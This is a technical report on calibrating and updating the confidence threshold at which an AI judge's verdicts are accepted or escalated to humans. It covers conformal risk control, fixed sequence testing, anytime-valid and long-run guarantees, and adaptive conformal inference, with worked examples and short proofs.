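# Updating the escalation threshold of an AI judge as human labels arrive

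## How an AI judge with an escalation threshold is calibrated once

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other models, most often by reading a question with two candidate answers and naming the better one. Developers use such judges to rank models, build training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, because paying people to read millions of comparisons would cost too much. A judge only approximates human opinion, and it can be wrong while reporting high confidence. One remedy is to let the judge decide only the items on which its confidence is high and leave the rest to a human. The operator (whoever runs the system) uses a batch of human labels to set the escalation threshold, the confidence level that separates the two groups, before the system goes live. More human labels arrive afterwards, but using them to update the threshold is difficult because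 the statistical guarantee for the first setting does not automatically apply to the new one.

### Confidence, threshold and risk

Each verdict comes with a confidence score, which should be higher the more likely a human is to agree. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system accepts the verdict and uses it without a human deciding the item. Otherwise, it escalates the item to a human. Lowering, or loosening, the threshold means the system accepts more verdicts.

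Three quantities describe how well a threshold performs. The automation rate is the share of all items on which the system accepts the judge's verdict. Selective risk is the share of accepted verdicts that the human would disagree with. Overall risk counts the same disagreements as a share of all items, including escalated ones, so it equals selective risk multiplied by the automation rate. Many papers call the automation rate "coverage" and overall risk "marginal risk". The two risks can differ widely. For example, a judge that decides one item in ten and gets half of those wrong has an overall risk of 5% and a selective risk of 50%.

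In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 items a day. Its operator wants a selective risk of at most 10%, with at most a 5% chance that the calibration misses this target. The items fall into three bands of confidence. The high band holds 50% of items, and the judge disagrees with humans on 4% of them. The middle band holds 30%, with 12% disagreement, and the low band holds 20%, with 35% disagreement.

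| Verdicts accepted | Automation rate | Wrong accepted verdicts a day | Selective risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band only | 50% | 20 | 4% | 2% |
| High and middle bands | 80% | 56 | 7% | 5.6% |
| All three bands | 100% | 126 | 12.6% | 12.6% |

The best of these settings accepts the high and middle bands and sends 200 items a day to humans. The middle band's error rate is 12%, above the 10% target, but the setting still meets the target because selective risk is averaged over all accepted items and the high band lowers that average. An operator who needs an error rate of at most 10% within every kind of item needs a stronger guarantee.

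### Exchangeability and conformal calibration

The operator does not know the disagreement rates in the table and must estimate them from a calibration set, which contains items with both a judge's verdict and a human label. Applying these estimates to future items requires exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration items and the new item is equally probable. Under this assumption, if someone shuffled tomorrow's item into 500 calibration items, nothing in the data could reveal which one it was. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. The assumption fails if someone picked the calibration items for their difficulty, or if the incoming items grow harder over the year.

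Conformal methods get their guarantees from this symmetry alone. Among 501 exchangeable items with distinct scores, the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 501 ranks, however poor the judge and whatever the distribution of items. Conformal risk control applies the same idea to losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) restates the rule for losses between 0 and 1. The operator adds up the losses on the $n$ calibration items, adds 1 for the unseen item, which is the largest loss it could have, and divides by $n+1$. If the operator picks the loosest threshold that keeps this average at or below the limit $\alpha$, the expected loss on the next item is at most $\alpha$.

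This works directly for overall risk, where the loss is 1 when a verdict is accepted and wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 500 labels and a limit of 10%, the operator may loosen the threshold until it accepts 49 wrong verdicts in the calibration set. The proof requires that the loss never fall as the threshold loosens, which holds here because loosening can add accepted errors but not remove them. Selective risk, the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, lacks this property because a slightly looser threshold may admit a run of correct verdicts and lower that share. Angelopoulos warns that the guarantee "can fail arbitrarily badly" for losses of this kind.

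### The calibration in *Trust or Escalate*

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, ICLR 2025) uses hypothesis tests to control selective risk instead. The procedure starts from a confidence score based on what the paper calls simulated annotators, because the probability that a model assigns to its own verdict badly overstates agreement with humans, even for GPT-4-turbo. The prompt shows the model a few comparisons with one human annotator's preferences, and the model predicts how that annotator would judge the new pair. The operator repeats this for several annotators, typically five with five examples each, and averages the predicted probabilities. The verdict is the answer with the higher average, and that average is the confidence. When the simulated annotators disagree, the confidence falls towards one half.

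On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, this cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement) from 0.217 to 0.095. The error still fell to 0.113 when Jung and colleagues put coin-flip labels on the examples, so most of the gain on that benchmark seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging rather than from simulating people. The human preferences mattered more on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, where the error was 0.079 with random labels and 0.039 with real ones. The guarantee remains valid even when the confidence score is poor, but fewer verdicts pass.

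With the score settled, the operator chooses the permitted selective risk $\alpha$ and the permitted failure probability $\delta$, collects the calibration set, and lists candidate thresholds from the strictest down. At a threshold $\lambda$, suppose that $n$ calibration items pass and that humans disagree on $k$ of them. The observed rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, so the procedure works with an exact upper bound:

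$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda)=\sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\}.$$

This bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which a count of $k$ or lower would still occur with probability at least $\delta$. If the bound is at most $\alpha$, the threshold passes and the operator tries the next looser one. The search stops at the first failure, and the operator uses the last threshold that passed.

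For example, 500 calibration items might mirror the three bands exactly, with the edges of the bands as the candidate thresholds. The high band has 250 verdicts with 10 disagreements, which gives a bound of about 6.7% at $\delta=0.05$. Adding the middle band gives 400 verdicts with 28 disagreements and a bound of about 9.5%, which narrowly passes. With all 500 items, the observed disagreement rate alone is 12.6%, which is too high, so the search ends and the system accepts verdicts in the high and middle bands.

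This procedure, called fixed sequence testing, is valid because the thresholds are tested in a fixed order. Each bound alone is wrong with probability at most 5%, but an operator who computed a hundred bounds and kept the most convenient one would favour thresholds whose risk looked low by chance. Consider the first threshold on the list whose true risk exceeds $\alpha$. To end up with any bad threshold, the search has to pass this one, which happens only if this single bound is wrong, with probability at most $\delta$. So $\delta$ does not have to be divided among the candidates. The proof by Jung and colleagues goes from "the bound holds at each threshold" to "the bound holds at the chosen threshold" in one line, and the argument about the first bad threshold fills in the step between them. They justify the downward order by noting that risk tends to rise as the threshold loosens. Validity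 does not depend on that tendency, but how far the search gets does, because one unlucky failure ends it.

The operator must fix the list of thresholds before looking at the labels, and the first threshold must not be too strict. Even with no disagreements, it takes 29 accepted items to bring the bound under 10% at $\delta=0.05$, so a search that starts where only a dozen items pass stops immediately and escalates everything.

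What the operator gets in the end is this statement, where $f$ is the judge's verdict, $c$ its confidence and $\hat\lambda$ the chosen threshold:

$$P\big[\,P(f(x)=y_{\text{human}}\mid c(x)\ge\hat\lambda)\ge 1-\alpha\,\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over new items, and the outer probability is over draws of the calibration set. If a hundred operators each drew their own 500 items from the same source, about 95 or more of them should get a threshold with a true selective risk of at most 10%, but no operator could tell whether theirs was one of them. The statement also doesn't cap the error rate on any particular day. A threshold with a true risk of 9.9% satisfies it and will still produce many days with an error rate above 10%.

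### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 5,200 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They used a chain of three judges. Mistral-7B judged each item first, GPT-3.5-turbo received the items Mistral-7B was unsure about, and GPT-4-turbo received those GPT-3.5-turbo was also unsure about. "Escalate" in their title refers to these handovers to a stronger model, but in this report an item is escalated only when the last judge also abstains. The procedure calibrates each judge on the items that earlier judges passed on and gives each a third of $\delta$, so the three failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$.

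The target was 85% agreement, or a selective risk of 15%. They drew 500 calibration items at random, measured agreement on held-out items, and repeated this 1,000 times. The chain reached the target in 91.0% of the runs, just above the guaranteed 90% ($\delta = 0.1$), and it decided 63.2% of the items. GPT-4-turbo handled only 17.5% of the evaluations.

In the comparisons, GPT-4-turbo without abstention never met the target. Taking its stated probability at face value, with the threshold at 0.85, met the target in 0.1% of runs. Choosing the loosest threshold whose *observed* disagreement was under 15%, a reasonable first approach, met it in 54.4% of runs while deciding 60.9% of the items. A success rate near half is expected, because this rule aims at the limit itself and sampling error can put the true disagreement on either side of it.

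When the confidence score came from five simulated annotators, the chain cost 2.85 times as much in API fees as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every item. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much as that baseline and still decided 60.9% of items, about two percentage points fewer than with five.

Jung and colleagues also had three to five people judge each of 600 sampled comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on items the judges decided, compared with 81.5% on items the judges abstained from. The judges therefore tend to abstain on questions where people also disagree more, so the human label for an escalated item depends partly on who gives it.

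In a further test, they calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from a disjoint group. This breaks an assumption of the proof, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs at every level they tried, although at 85% agreement it decided 55.4% of items. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one fairly mild kind of change.

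### Two later one-time methods

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, ICML 2026) requires less certainty, which lets it automate more verdicts. Its judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the method averages the two probabilities, so that a bias towards the first answer shows up as uncertainty. The score is the entropy of this average. In calibration, each correct accepted verdict contributes $-\alpha$ and each wrong one $1-\alpha$, and the operator takes the loosest threshold at which the total is $-1$ or lower. *LEC* (2025) had introduced this kind of linear constraint for selective prediction. In the running example, the high and middle bands total $28\times0.9-372\times0.1=-12$, so the operator can also accept roughly 44 of the 100 low-band items, provided the score orders items finely enough and errors are spread evenly.

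Badshah and colleagues' theorem bounds selective risk by $\alpha$ on average over both calibration sets and new items. It contains no $\delta$ and gives no guarantee for the one calibration set an operator has. The experiment used 2,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons without ties, half of them for calibration, and a risk target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the four judges accepted between 43.0% and 58.3% of items at an average risk of 9.7% to 9.9%. Because these averages are so close to the target, the risk could have exceeded 10% on many individual splits.

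Even the averaged claim seems weaker than its wording. The proof treats the calibration items and the new item as interchangeable *at the same chosen threshold*, but only the calibration items helped choose that threshold. Angelopoulos writes out the identity that exchangeability does supply, which uses a separate threshold for each item, computed with that item left out. He corrects the bound by adding an allowance for instability, meaning how far the threshold is expected to shift when one item is left out. For a close relative of the rule, with 500 labels and a 10% target, selective risk can exceed the target by at most about 0.36 percentage points for each place in the ranking that the threshold is expected to shift. He expects the shift to be small when the confidence score ranks verdicts reasonably well, and the measured risks are consistent with that. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for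 Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses the same loss but establishes control only in the limit of large calibration sets, while *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a safety margin to cover the instability. The budget rule is probably fine in practice, but its finite-sample theorem needs the allowance for instability.

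*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, August 2026), by the same three researchers, returns to tests with a failure probability $\delta$. The judge checks factual answers. If its confidence is below a first threshold, it searches the web and judges again, and if its confidence is then below a second threshold, it abstains. With a permitted risk of 20%, the share of questions in the HotpotQA dataset that one judge (Qwen3-8B) decided rose from 5% to 74%. The exact binomial bound holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments search a large grid of pairs for the one that accepts the most items. The pairs have no natural order in which to test them one by one, so extending the guarantee to the search means dividing $\delta$ by the number of pairs. With this correction, the share decided drops from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on another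 dataset, Natural Questions. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too pessimistic, since neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same items, and observed error stayed within the target without it. Another language model produced the reference labels in the main results by comparing answers with a key, so the experiments do not measure agreement with people.

All these methods calibrate once and then leave the threshold alone, which wastes information. In the running example, if the true selective risk were 7%, somewhat over a third of calibration sets would have 30 or more disagreements among the 400 accepted items, enough to push the bound just past 10%. The operator would then have to fall back on the high band and send 500 items a day to humans instead of 200. With 2,000 labels in the same proportions, the bound for the two bands would be about 8.1%, and it would almost never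 exceed 10% at that true risk.

Escalation produces 200 human labels a day, so by the third day they outnumber the original calibration set. They seem to fill the need for more labels, but using them raises two problems. Each time the operator recomputes the bound after a new batch, there is another chance of a false pass, and the new labels cover only items on which the judge was unsure. The operator therefore needs to know how these labels can be used while still promising that accepted verdicts agree with humans.

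## What a guarantee that must hold over time can mean

If an operator calibrates once, the guarantee that accepted verdicts agree with humans at least 90% of the time applies to a single threshold. If the operator revises the threshold as labels arrive, the guarantee becomes ambiguous, because it could apply to the threshold in use on one day, to the average over a year, or to every threshold the system will ever use.

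### Four kinds of guarantee

Number the items $t=1,2,\dots$ in order of arrival. The operator sets the threshold for item $t$ from past data only, before seeing that item's label. Let $a_t=1$ if the system accepts the verdict and 0 if it escalates the item, and let $w_t=1$ if the human would disagree with the verdict. Given everything observed so far, the threshold in force has a risk $\rho_t$, which can be either of two quantities:

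$$\text{selective: } P(w_t=1\mid a_t=1,\ \text{past}),\qquad \text{overall: } P(a_tw_t=1\mid \text{past}).$$

A fixed-time guarantee concerns a single time $t$ that the operator names in advance:

$$P(\rho_t\le\alpha)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The procedure of Jung and colleagues gives this guarantee for selective risk at the moment of calibration.

An averaged guarantee covers every time, but takes each one separately and averages over all the streams that could have occurred:

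$$E[\rho_t]\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } t .$$

For selective risk, papers usually bound $P(w_t=1\mid a_t=1)$ instead, which gives more weight to streams on which the system accepts more. An averaged guarantee gives an operator little information about the one stream they have. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example in which a standard conformal method with 500 calibration items and a 10% limit has a 48% chance of drawing a calibration set that leaves the true error rate above 10%.

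A long-run guarantee involves no probability at all. It counts the errors that actually occur on one stream, and it holds for every possible sequence of items and labels:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_tw_t\le\alpha+\varepsilon_T,\qquad \varepsilon_T\to 0 .$$

This is the version for overall risk. For selective risk, the sum is divided by the number of accepted verdicts instead of $T$.

An anytime-valid guarantee limits the chance that any threshold in the series is ever too risky:

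$$P(\rho_t\le\alpha\ \text{ for all } t)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The only difference from the fixed-time formula is that "for all $t$" now stands inside the probability. Hultberg and colleagues define anytime-valid risk control in this way for prediction sets, which are sets of answers meant to contain the true one:

$$P\big(\forall n:\ E[\ell(C_{\lambda_n}(X),Y)\mid D_n]\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $D_n$ is the first $n$ labelled items, $\lambda_n$ is the threshold chosen from them, and $\ell$ is the loss. For a judge, an accepted verdict counts as a set with one answer, and an escalation counts as a set with both. The set misses the human's answer only when the system accepts a wrong verdict, so the definition limits overall risk. The inner expectation is over a new item, with the $n$ labels held fixed, and the outer probability is over the infinite sequence of labels. All items must be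 drawn independently from the same fixed distribution.

An anytime-valid guarantee allows only slightly less observed risk than a fixed-time one. In their comparison, the operator picks the loosest threshold whose observed overall risk is at most $\alpha$ minus a safety margin, and the averaged, fixed-time and anytime-valid guarantees differ only in that margin. With 500 labels, $\alpha=10\%$ and $\delta=0.05$, their formulas allow an observed risk of 9.8% for the averaged guarantee, 5.8% for the fixed-time one and 5.2% for the anytime-valid one. With 5,000 labels, the fixed-time and anytime-valid limits rise to 8.9% and 8.3%. In the running example, accepting the high and middle bands gave an observed overall risk of 5.6%, which passes the fixed-time test but narrowly fails the anytime-valid one. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, it would pass both.

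### Which methods give which guarantee

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, sort a dozen earlier methods by the kind of guarantee and the kind of risk, and find none that combines anytime validity with selective risk the way theirs does. Some of their entries conflict with other accounts, so it is worth checking an entry against the method's own paper before relying on it. They list conformal risk control as a high-probability guarantee on selective risk, but Hultberg and colleagues describe it as control on average over calibration sets, and Angelopoulos warns that it can fail badly for losses such as selective risk. Khosravi and Huo also list an online method by Weinstein and Ramdas (2020) under overall risk, although their appendix describes it as controlling the false coverage rate, which counts errors among selected items only.

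An earlier paper, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), also combines anytime validity with selective risk. It computes an anytime-valid upper bound on overall risk (the share of items in a window that are accepted and wrong) and a lower bound on the automation rate (the share accepted). Dividing the first bound by the second gives an upper bound on selective risk. For example, if overall risk is at most 6% and the automation rate is at least 75%, selective risk is at most 8%. Khosravi and Huo's statement that selective risk cannot be derived from overall risk is true only when the automation rate is unknown, and an operator can measure that rate by counting acceptances, without any human labels.

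The table below gives examples of each combination, including three methods not yet introduced. Risk-controlling prediction sets (Bates and colleagues, 2021) bound a loss with high probability at one sample size. Learn then Test (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) does the same by testing candidate thresholds. Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) moves the threshold after every label.

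| Guarantee | Overall risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | Risk-controlling prediction sets | Jung and colleagues; Learn then Test |
| Averaged | Conformal risk control | LEC and SCOPE, with an allowance for instability |
| Long-run | Adaptive conformal inference | No method in Khosravi and Huo's list |
| Anytime-valid | Hultberg and colleagues | *Drift-to-Action Controllers*; Khosravi and Huo, with slack |

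The word "marginal" does not reliably show which of these categories a guarantee belongs to, and the only safe way to tell is from the formula. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses the word for the averaged guarantee. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses "marginal coverage" for the long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, in contrast to guarantees for separate groups of items. Khosravi and Huo's "marginal risk" is overall risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) notes that selective risk coincides with the "marginal false discovery rate".

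### Risk in the population and errors on the stream

The definition of Hultberg and colleagues limits the risk of the deployed threshold in the population, meaning the error rate it would have over endless new items from the same source. A contract or a dashboard more often refers to the realised error rate, the share of wrong verdicts among those accepted so far:

$$\hat r_T=\frac{\sum_{t\le T}a_tw_t}{\sum_{t\le T}a_t}.$$

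The realised rate, like the error rate on a single day, can exceed the limit even when the threshold is safe. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 10% and the true risk of the threshold is 8%. The first accepted verdict has an 8% chance of being wrong, which would make the realised rate 100%. After 100 accepted verdicts, the realised rate still has about an 18% chance of being above 10%. So no system that accepts verdicts at this risk can keep the realised rate under 10% at every moment with 95% certainty.

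A promise about the realised rate therefore needs some slack, which can shrink as verdicts accumulate. Khosravi and Huo state their aim as $\hat r_T\le\alpha$ for all $T$, but what they prove is

$$\hat r_T\le\alpha+O(N_T^{-1/2})\quad\text{for all } T$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $N_T$ is the number of accepted verdicts. If the risk drifts, the bound has a further term for the drift. The reasoning is that if every threshold was safe when it was in force, errors can exceed the limit only by bad luck, and the effect of luck on an average fades. The theorem does not give the constants in the slack, so an operator cannot read off a figure to put in a contract.

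### Three hard cases

Suppose a system accepts 10,000 verdicts, of which the first 9,000 are right and the last 1,000 are wrong. The average error rate is 10%, so the stream meets a 10% limit on the long-run average. Even an auditor who recomputed the rate after every verdict would never find a breach, because the rate stays at 0% for the first 9,000 verdicts and then climbs to 10% without exceeding it.

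An averaged guarantee can also miss the collapse. If the block of 1,000 errors starts at a different point on each possible stream, so that one stream in ten is inside its block at any given time, the average risk is always 10% even though every stream collapses. A fixed-time guarantee doesn't help if the chosen time falls among the first 9,000 verdicts. If the judge's true risk rose to 100%, the anytime-valid guarantee on $\rho_t$ does exclude this stream, except with probability $\delta$. But the proof by Hultberg and colleagues assumes that the source doesn't change, in which case such a collapse would practically never happen, so their method doesn't protect against it.

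The order of the errors strongly affects realised rates. If the 1,000 errors come first, the realised rate starts at 100% and stays above the limit until the last verdict. A limit on the running average from the first day is strict at first and loosens as verdicts accumulate. After 100,000 accepted verdicts with 5% errors, the system could make 5,555 wrong verdicts in a row before the realised rate passed 10%.

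The second case is a judge that accepts every tenth item regardless of its content. At most a tenth of all items can be both accepted and wrong, however bad the judge is. If it picks answers by coin flip, half of its accepted verdicts are wrong. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an equivalent example for prediction sets, in which a procedure never uses the data. Its sets include every possible answer on 90% of the steps and almost none on the rest, which achieves 90% coverage up to a rounding error.

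A stronger guarantee over time does not solve this problem. If the judge instead accepts each item with probability one tenth, the overall risk of every item is at most 10% whatever happened before. This useless judge therefore satisfies all four kinds of guarantee on any stream, without any labels. The operator has to control selective risk to rule it out. In a less extreme test, Khosravi and Huo applied an anytime-valid method for overall risk to simulated data with a 10% limit. Overall risk was 4.2%, but selective risk was 14.7%, which implies that the system accepted a little under 30% of items.

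In the third case, an operator recalibrates 1,000 times, and each new threshold has a 5% chance of being too risky. The chance that at least one threshold is too risky could be anything from 5% to 100%, depending on how the failures overlap. If failures were independent, at least one would be more likely than not after 14 recalibrations and practically certain after 1,000. In practice, consecutive calibration sets share most of their labels, so failures tend to occur together and the chance of at least one grows more slowly.

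If the operator recomputes the threshold after each label and continues indefinitely, the chance that a fixed-time method at some point picks a threshold with a true risk above $\alpha$ reaches 100%. Hultberg and colleagues show this under a mild continuity condition. As labels accumulate, the method's margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Random fluctuations in the observed error rate occasionally reach a size of order $\sqrt{\log\log n/n}$, which shrinks slightly more slowly. A fluctuation therefore exceeds the margin infinitely often, and the method then picks a threshold that is too risky. The margin that Hultberg and colleagues use shrinks at the slower rate, and they prove that no faster rate can work.

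A cruder solution for exactly 1,000 recalibrations is to allow each one a failure probability of 0.005%, so that the total is at most 5%. At a 10% limit on selective risk, even a judge with no observed errors would then need 94 accepted calibration items to pass, up from 29.

### The argument from a contract on one deployment

Khosravi and Huo argue that some operators need anytime validity. Their example is a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model. Its contract requires that an automatic checker flag no more than 5% of the answers released at that hospital, and the other party may evaluate the rate at any time.

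The contract counts only released answers, so the guarantee has to concern selective risk. The blind judge above shows why a careful customer would insist on this.

Khosravi and Huo next point out that the contract binds one hospital. There is no population of hospitals to average over, so they argue that a guarantee that holds on average over streams has the wrong target. They are right that such a guarantee permits a bad result at this hospital. But an anytime-valid guarantee also refers to streams that did not occur, because its $1-\delta$ is a probability over possible streams, and it could fail at this hospital too. They describe anytime validity as holding "on every realized stream", but their own theorem doesn't support this because it has a failure probability of $2\delta$. Of the four kinds of guarantee, only the long-run guarantee holds on every stream, and they reject it.

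They reject it because the contract applies at every moment, so a cluster of errors in the first thousand answers is already a breach, and good performance over the next hundred thousand cannot undo it. Most of the argument depends on this premise, which works only for a certain kind of contract. If the realised rate counts from the first answer with no allowance for chance, a single early error breaches the contract and no method can guarantee compliance. The contract therefore needs a minimum number of answers or some slack. If it names twelve evaluation dates a year, twelve fixed-time guarantees with a failure probability of $\delta/12$ each are enough to cover the thresholds in force on those dates. Anytime validity becomes necessary when the other party may check at unplanned times.

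Their experiments also omit part of the period that concerns them most, because they count violations only after the first 500 accepted answers. On one medical benchmark with a 20% limit, they started counting after 100 answers and still found no violations; the running error rate peaked at 14.9%. But in a test on mathematics problems with a 40% limit, the running rate reached 57.7% in at least one run after the first 500 answers. They report no violations there because their count allows for the slack.

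The last premise is that the hospital keeps updating its model, so the answers are not exchangeable and a one-time calibration does not carry over to later versions. Khosravi and Huo's method, which keeps a running measure of evidence for each candidate threshold, does not need exchangeability, but it does require that the risk not fall as the threshold loosens. It also requires either that a safe threshold stay safe for a set period or that the operator declare in advance an upper limit on the drift. A hospital that retrains its model every week can't be sure of either.

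Given these premises, a customer who may check at any time needs a guarantee on selective risk that holds at all times at once. The premises do not establish that such a guarantee is available on a stream that changes freely.

### The case for long-run averages

The main argument for long-run guarantees is that they need almost no assumptions. On an arbitrary stream, the past carries no information about the next item. A judge that has been right for a year may be wrong tomorrow, so an operator who must limit the risk of each item separately has to escalate everything. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) calls guarantees for a single step impossible in this setting and aims for coverage on average over time. The operator can meet an average target by becoming stricter after errors to make up for them.

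The resulting bounds can be tight. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) restates the bound for adaptive conformal inference. If the threshold moves on a scale from 0 to 1 with a step size of 0.05, the number of errors can exceed its target by at most 21, however long the stream and whatever it contains. With a 10% limit on overall risk, that means at most 1,021 accepted errors in 10,000 items. To achieve this, the method needs a label after every item, but a system that labels only escalated items does not get one for the items it accepts.

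In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) agree that researchers adopted long-run averages largely to avoid assumptions about the data. They object that a guarantee on the average does not make a method reliable at any particular time, and that a method can meet it without learning anything from the data. They prefer an intermediate assumption, that items are independent but their distribution may drift. This lets them measure how far the error probability is from its target at each step and add up the deviations.

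A very tight long-run bound also has a drawback when the stream is stable. Suppose a threshold has an overall risk of exactly 10%. Over 10,000 items, chance alone moves the number of errors up or down by about 30, and over 100,000 items by about 95. A method that may never exceed the target by more than 21 errors has to tighten the threshold after bad luck, even though nothing was wrong with it. Gui and colleagues prove that this drawback is unavoidable if the method must keep the average error rate, in both directions, closer to the target than order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ items. If deviations of order $1/\sqrt T$ are acceptable, a method can avoid it, up to constant factors. In that case, their method uses ordinary conformal calibration and overrides it only when the running total of errors is about to leave the permitted range.

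## Adaptive conformal inference: moving the threshold after every label

A long-run guarantee requires a rule that tightens the threshold after errors and loosens it when none occur. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the standard rule of this kind for prediction sets. If the last set missed the true answer, the method makes the next set a little larger, and otherwise a little smaller. It does this by adjusting a nominal error level, which determines the set. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies the same update directly to a threshold, and this form can also be used for a judge's escalation threshold.

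### Six rounds by hand

The system accepts the verdict on item $t$ if the judge's confidence is at least $\lambda_t$. Let $e_t=a_tw_t$, which is 1 if the system accepts the verdict and the human disagrees, and 0 otherwise. The next threshold is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\gamma(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on overall risk and $\gamma>0$ is a step size that the operator fixes in advance. An accepted error raises the threshold by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$. Every other outcome, escalation included, lowers it by $\gamma\alpha$. With a limit of 10%, it takes nine items without an error to undo one error.

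The following rounds use $\alpha=0.1$ and a large step size, $\gamma=0.1$, to make the movement visible.

| Round | Threshold | Confidence | Outcome | Error | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Accepted, human agrees | 0 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.70 | Escalated | 0 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.79 | Accepted, human disagrees | 1 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 | Escalated | 0 | 0.86 |
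| 5 | 0.86 | 0.95 | Accepted, human disagrees | 1 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.94 | Escalated | 0 | 0.94 |

The third item passes only because two rounds without an error have lowered the threshold. The fourth would have passed at the starting threshold, but the error just before it raised the threshold too high for it to pass.

### The proof

If the operator adds up the updates from 1 to $T$, all the intermediate thresholds cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping:

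$$\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1=\gamma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha T\Big).$$

So the threshold's total change is the step size times the running count of excess errors. In the table, two errors occurred in six items, and the limit allows 0.6, so the threshold rose by 0.1 × (2 − 0.6) = 0.14.

The threshold also has a ceiling. Confidence never exceeds 1, so at any threshold above 1 the system escalates the item, no accepted error can occur, and the threshold falls. A rise can therefore start only from 1 or below, and no single rise is larger than $\gamma(1-\alpha)$. Putting this ceiling into the sum and dividing by $\gamma T$ gives

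$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\le\alpha+\frac{1+\gamma(1-\alpha)-\lambda_1}{\gamma T}.$$

With $\gamma=0.01$, a limit of 10% and a starting threshold of 0.80, the extra term after 10,000 items is 0.21 percentage points, so the average overall risk is at most 10.21%, or 1,020 accepted errors. Starting at 0, where the system accepts everything, raises the maximum to 1,100 errors. After 100 items, the bound for a start at 0.80 is 30.9%, which is a very weak guarantee.

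Gibbs and Candès can prove both upper and lower bounds on the error rate because their prediction sets can become empty, and an empty set is always wrong. With a judge, no threshold guarantees an error. Even when the system accepts everything, a good judge may make so few errors that overall risk stays below $\alpha$, and the threshold then keeps falling below 0. The operator can prevent this by resetting any negative threshold to 0. The upper bound still holds, because each reset raises the threshold without an error, so the errors add up to less than the threshold's rise suggests.

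### What the proof assumes

The proof makes assumptions only about the labels and how the operator applies the rule, not about the items, the judge or the confidence score.

Above all, the operator has to check every accepted verdict. For an escalated item, $e_t$ is 0 whatever the human answers, so labels from escalated items don't affect the update. In the running example, the operator has to check 800 accepted verdicts a day on top of the 200 escalated items, so the judge saves no human work. If the operator skips the checks and counts unchecked verdicts as correct, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0 within 800 items at $\gamma=0.01$, which takes less than a day. Hou and colleagues describe a version for labels that arrive with a known probability, which is the basis for random audits.

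Each label also has to arrive before the next item. Gibbs and Candès list delayed and batched labels as an open problem, but the proof can be extended to a fixed delay. If every label comes $D$ items late, up to $D$ more errors can occur before the threshold reacts, and the same argument adds $D(1-\alpha)$ to the permitted number of errors. With $\alpha = 0.1$, 1,000 items a day and labels that arrive a day late, this adds 900 errors. Delay also affects the choice of step size, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) selects it separately for each delay in its experiments.

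Finally, the operator must let the threshold rise above 1. Suppose the judge starts to give wrong verdicts with a confidence of exactly 1. If the threshold is capped at 1, it stays there, the system accepts every one of these verdicts, and the error rate is 100% for as long as the fault lasts. Without the cap, an error at a threshold of 1 raises the threshold to 1.009, and the system escalates the next nine items before it accepts another.

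All this concerns overall risk. In the running example, accepting everything gives an overall risk of 12.6%, so a rule with a 10% limit settles where the system accepts the high and middle bands and somewhat over half of the low band. If errors are spread evenly within the low band, the automation rate is about 93% and selective risk is 10.8%, which is close to the 10% limit on overall risk only because the judge is good.

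### Updating on accepted verdicts only

The obvious way to control selective risk is to leave the threshold alone when the system escalates an item:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\gamma\,a_t(w_t-\alpha).$$

The telescoping argument still works. With $N_T$ accepted verdicts so far, the realised error rate among them is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{1+\gamma(1-\alpha)-\lambda_1}{\gamma N_T}.$$

This bound does not guarantee long-run selective risk, because the threshold can get stuck. Once it passes 1, the system escalates every item, and it keeps doing so even if an engineer repairs the judge, because only accepted verdicts update the threshold. With $\gamma=0.01$ and a starting threshold of 0.80, 23 wrong accepted verdicts in a row are enough to cause this. The bound still holds, because at $N_T=23$ its limit on the error rate is just over 100%.

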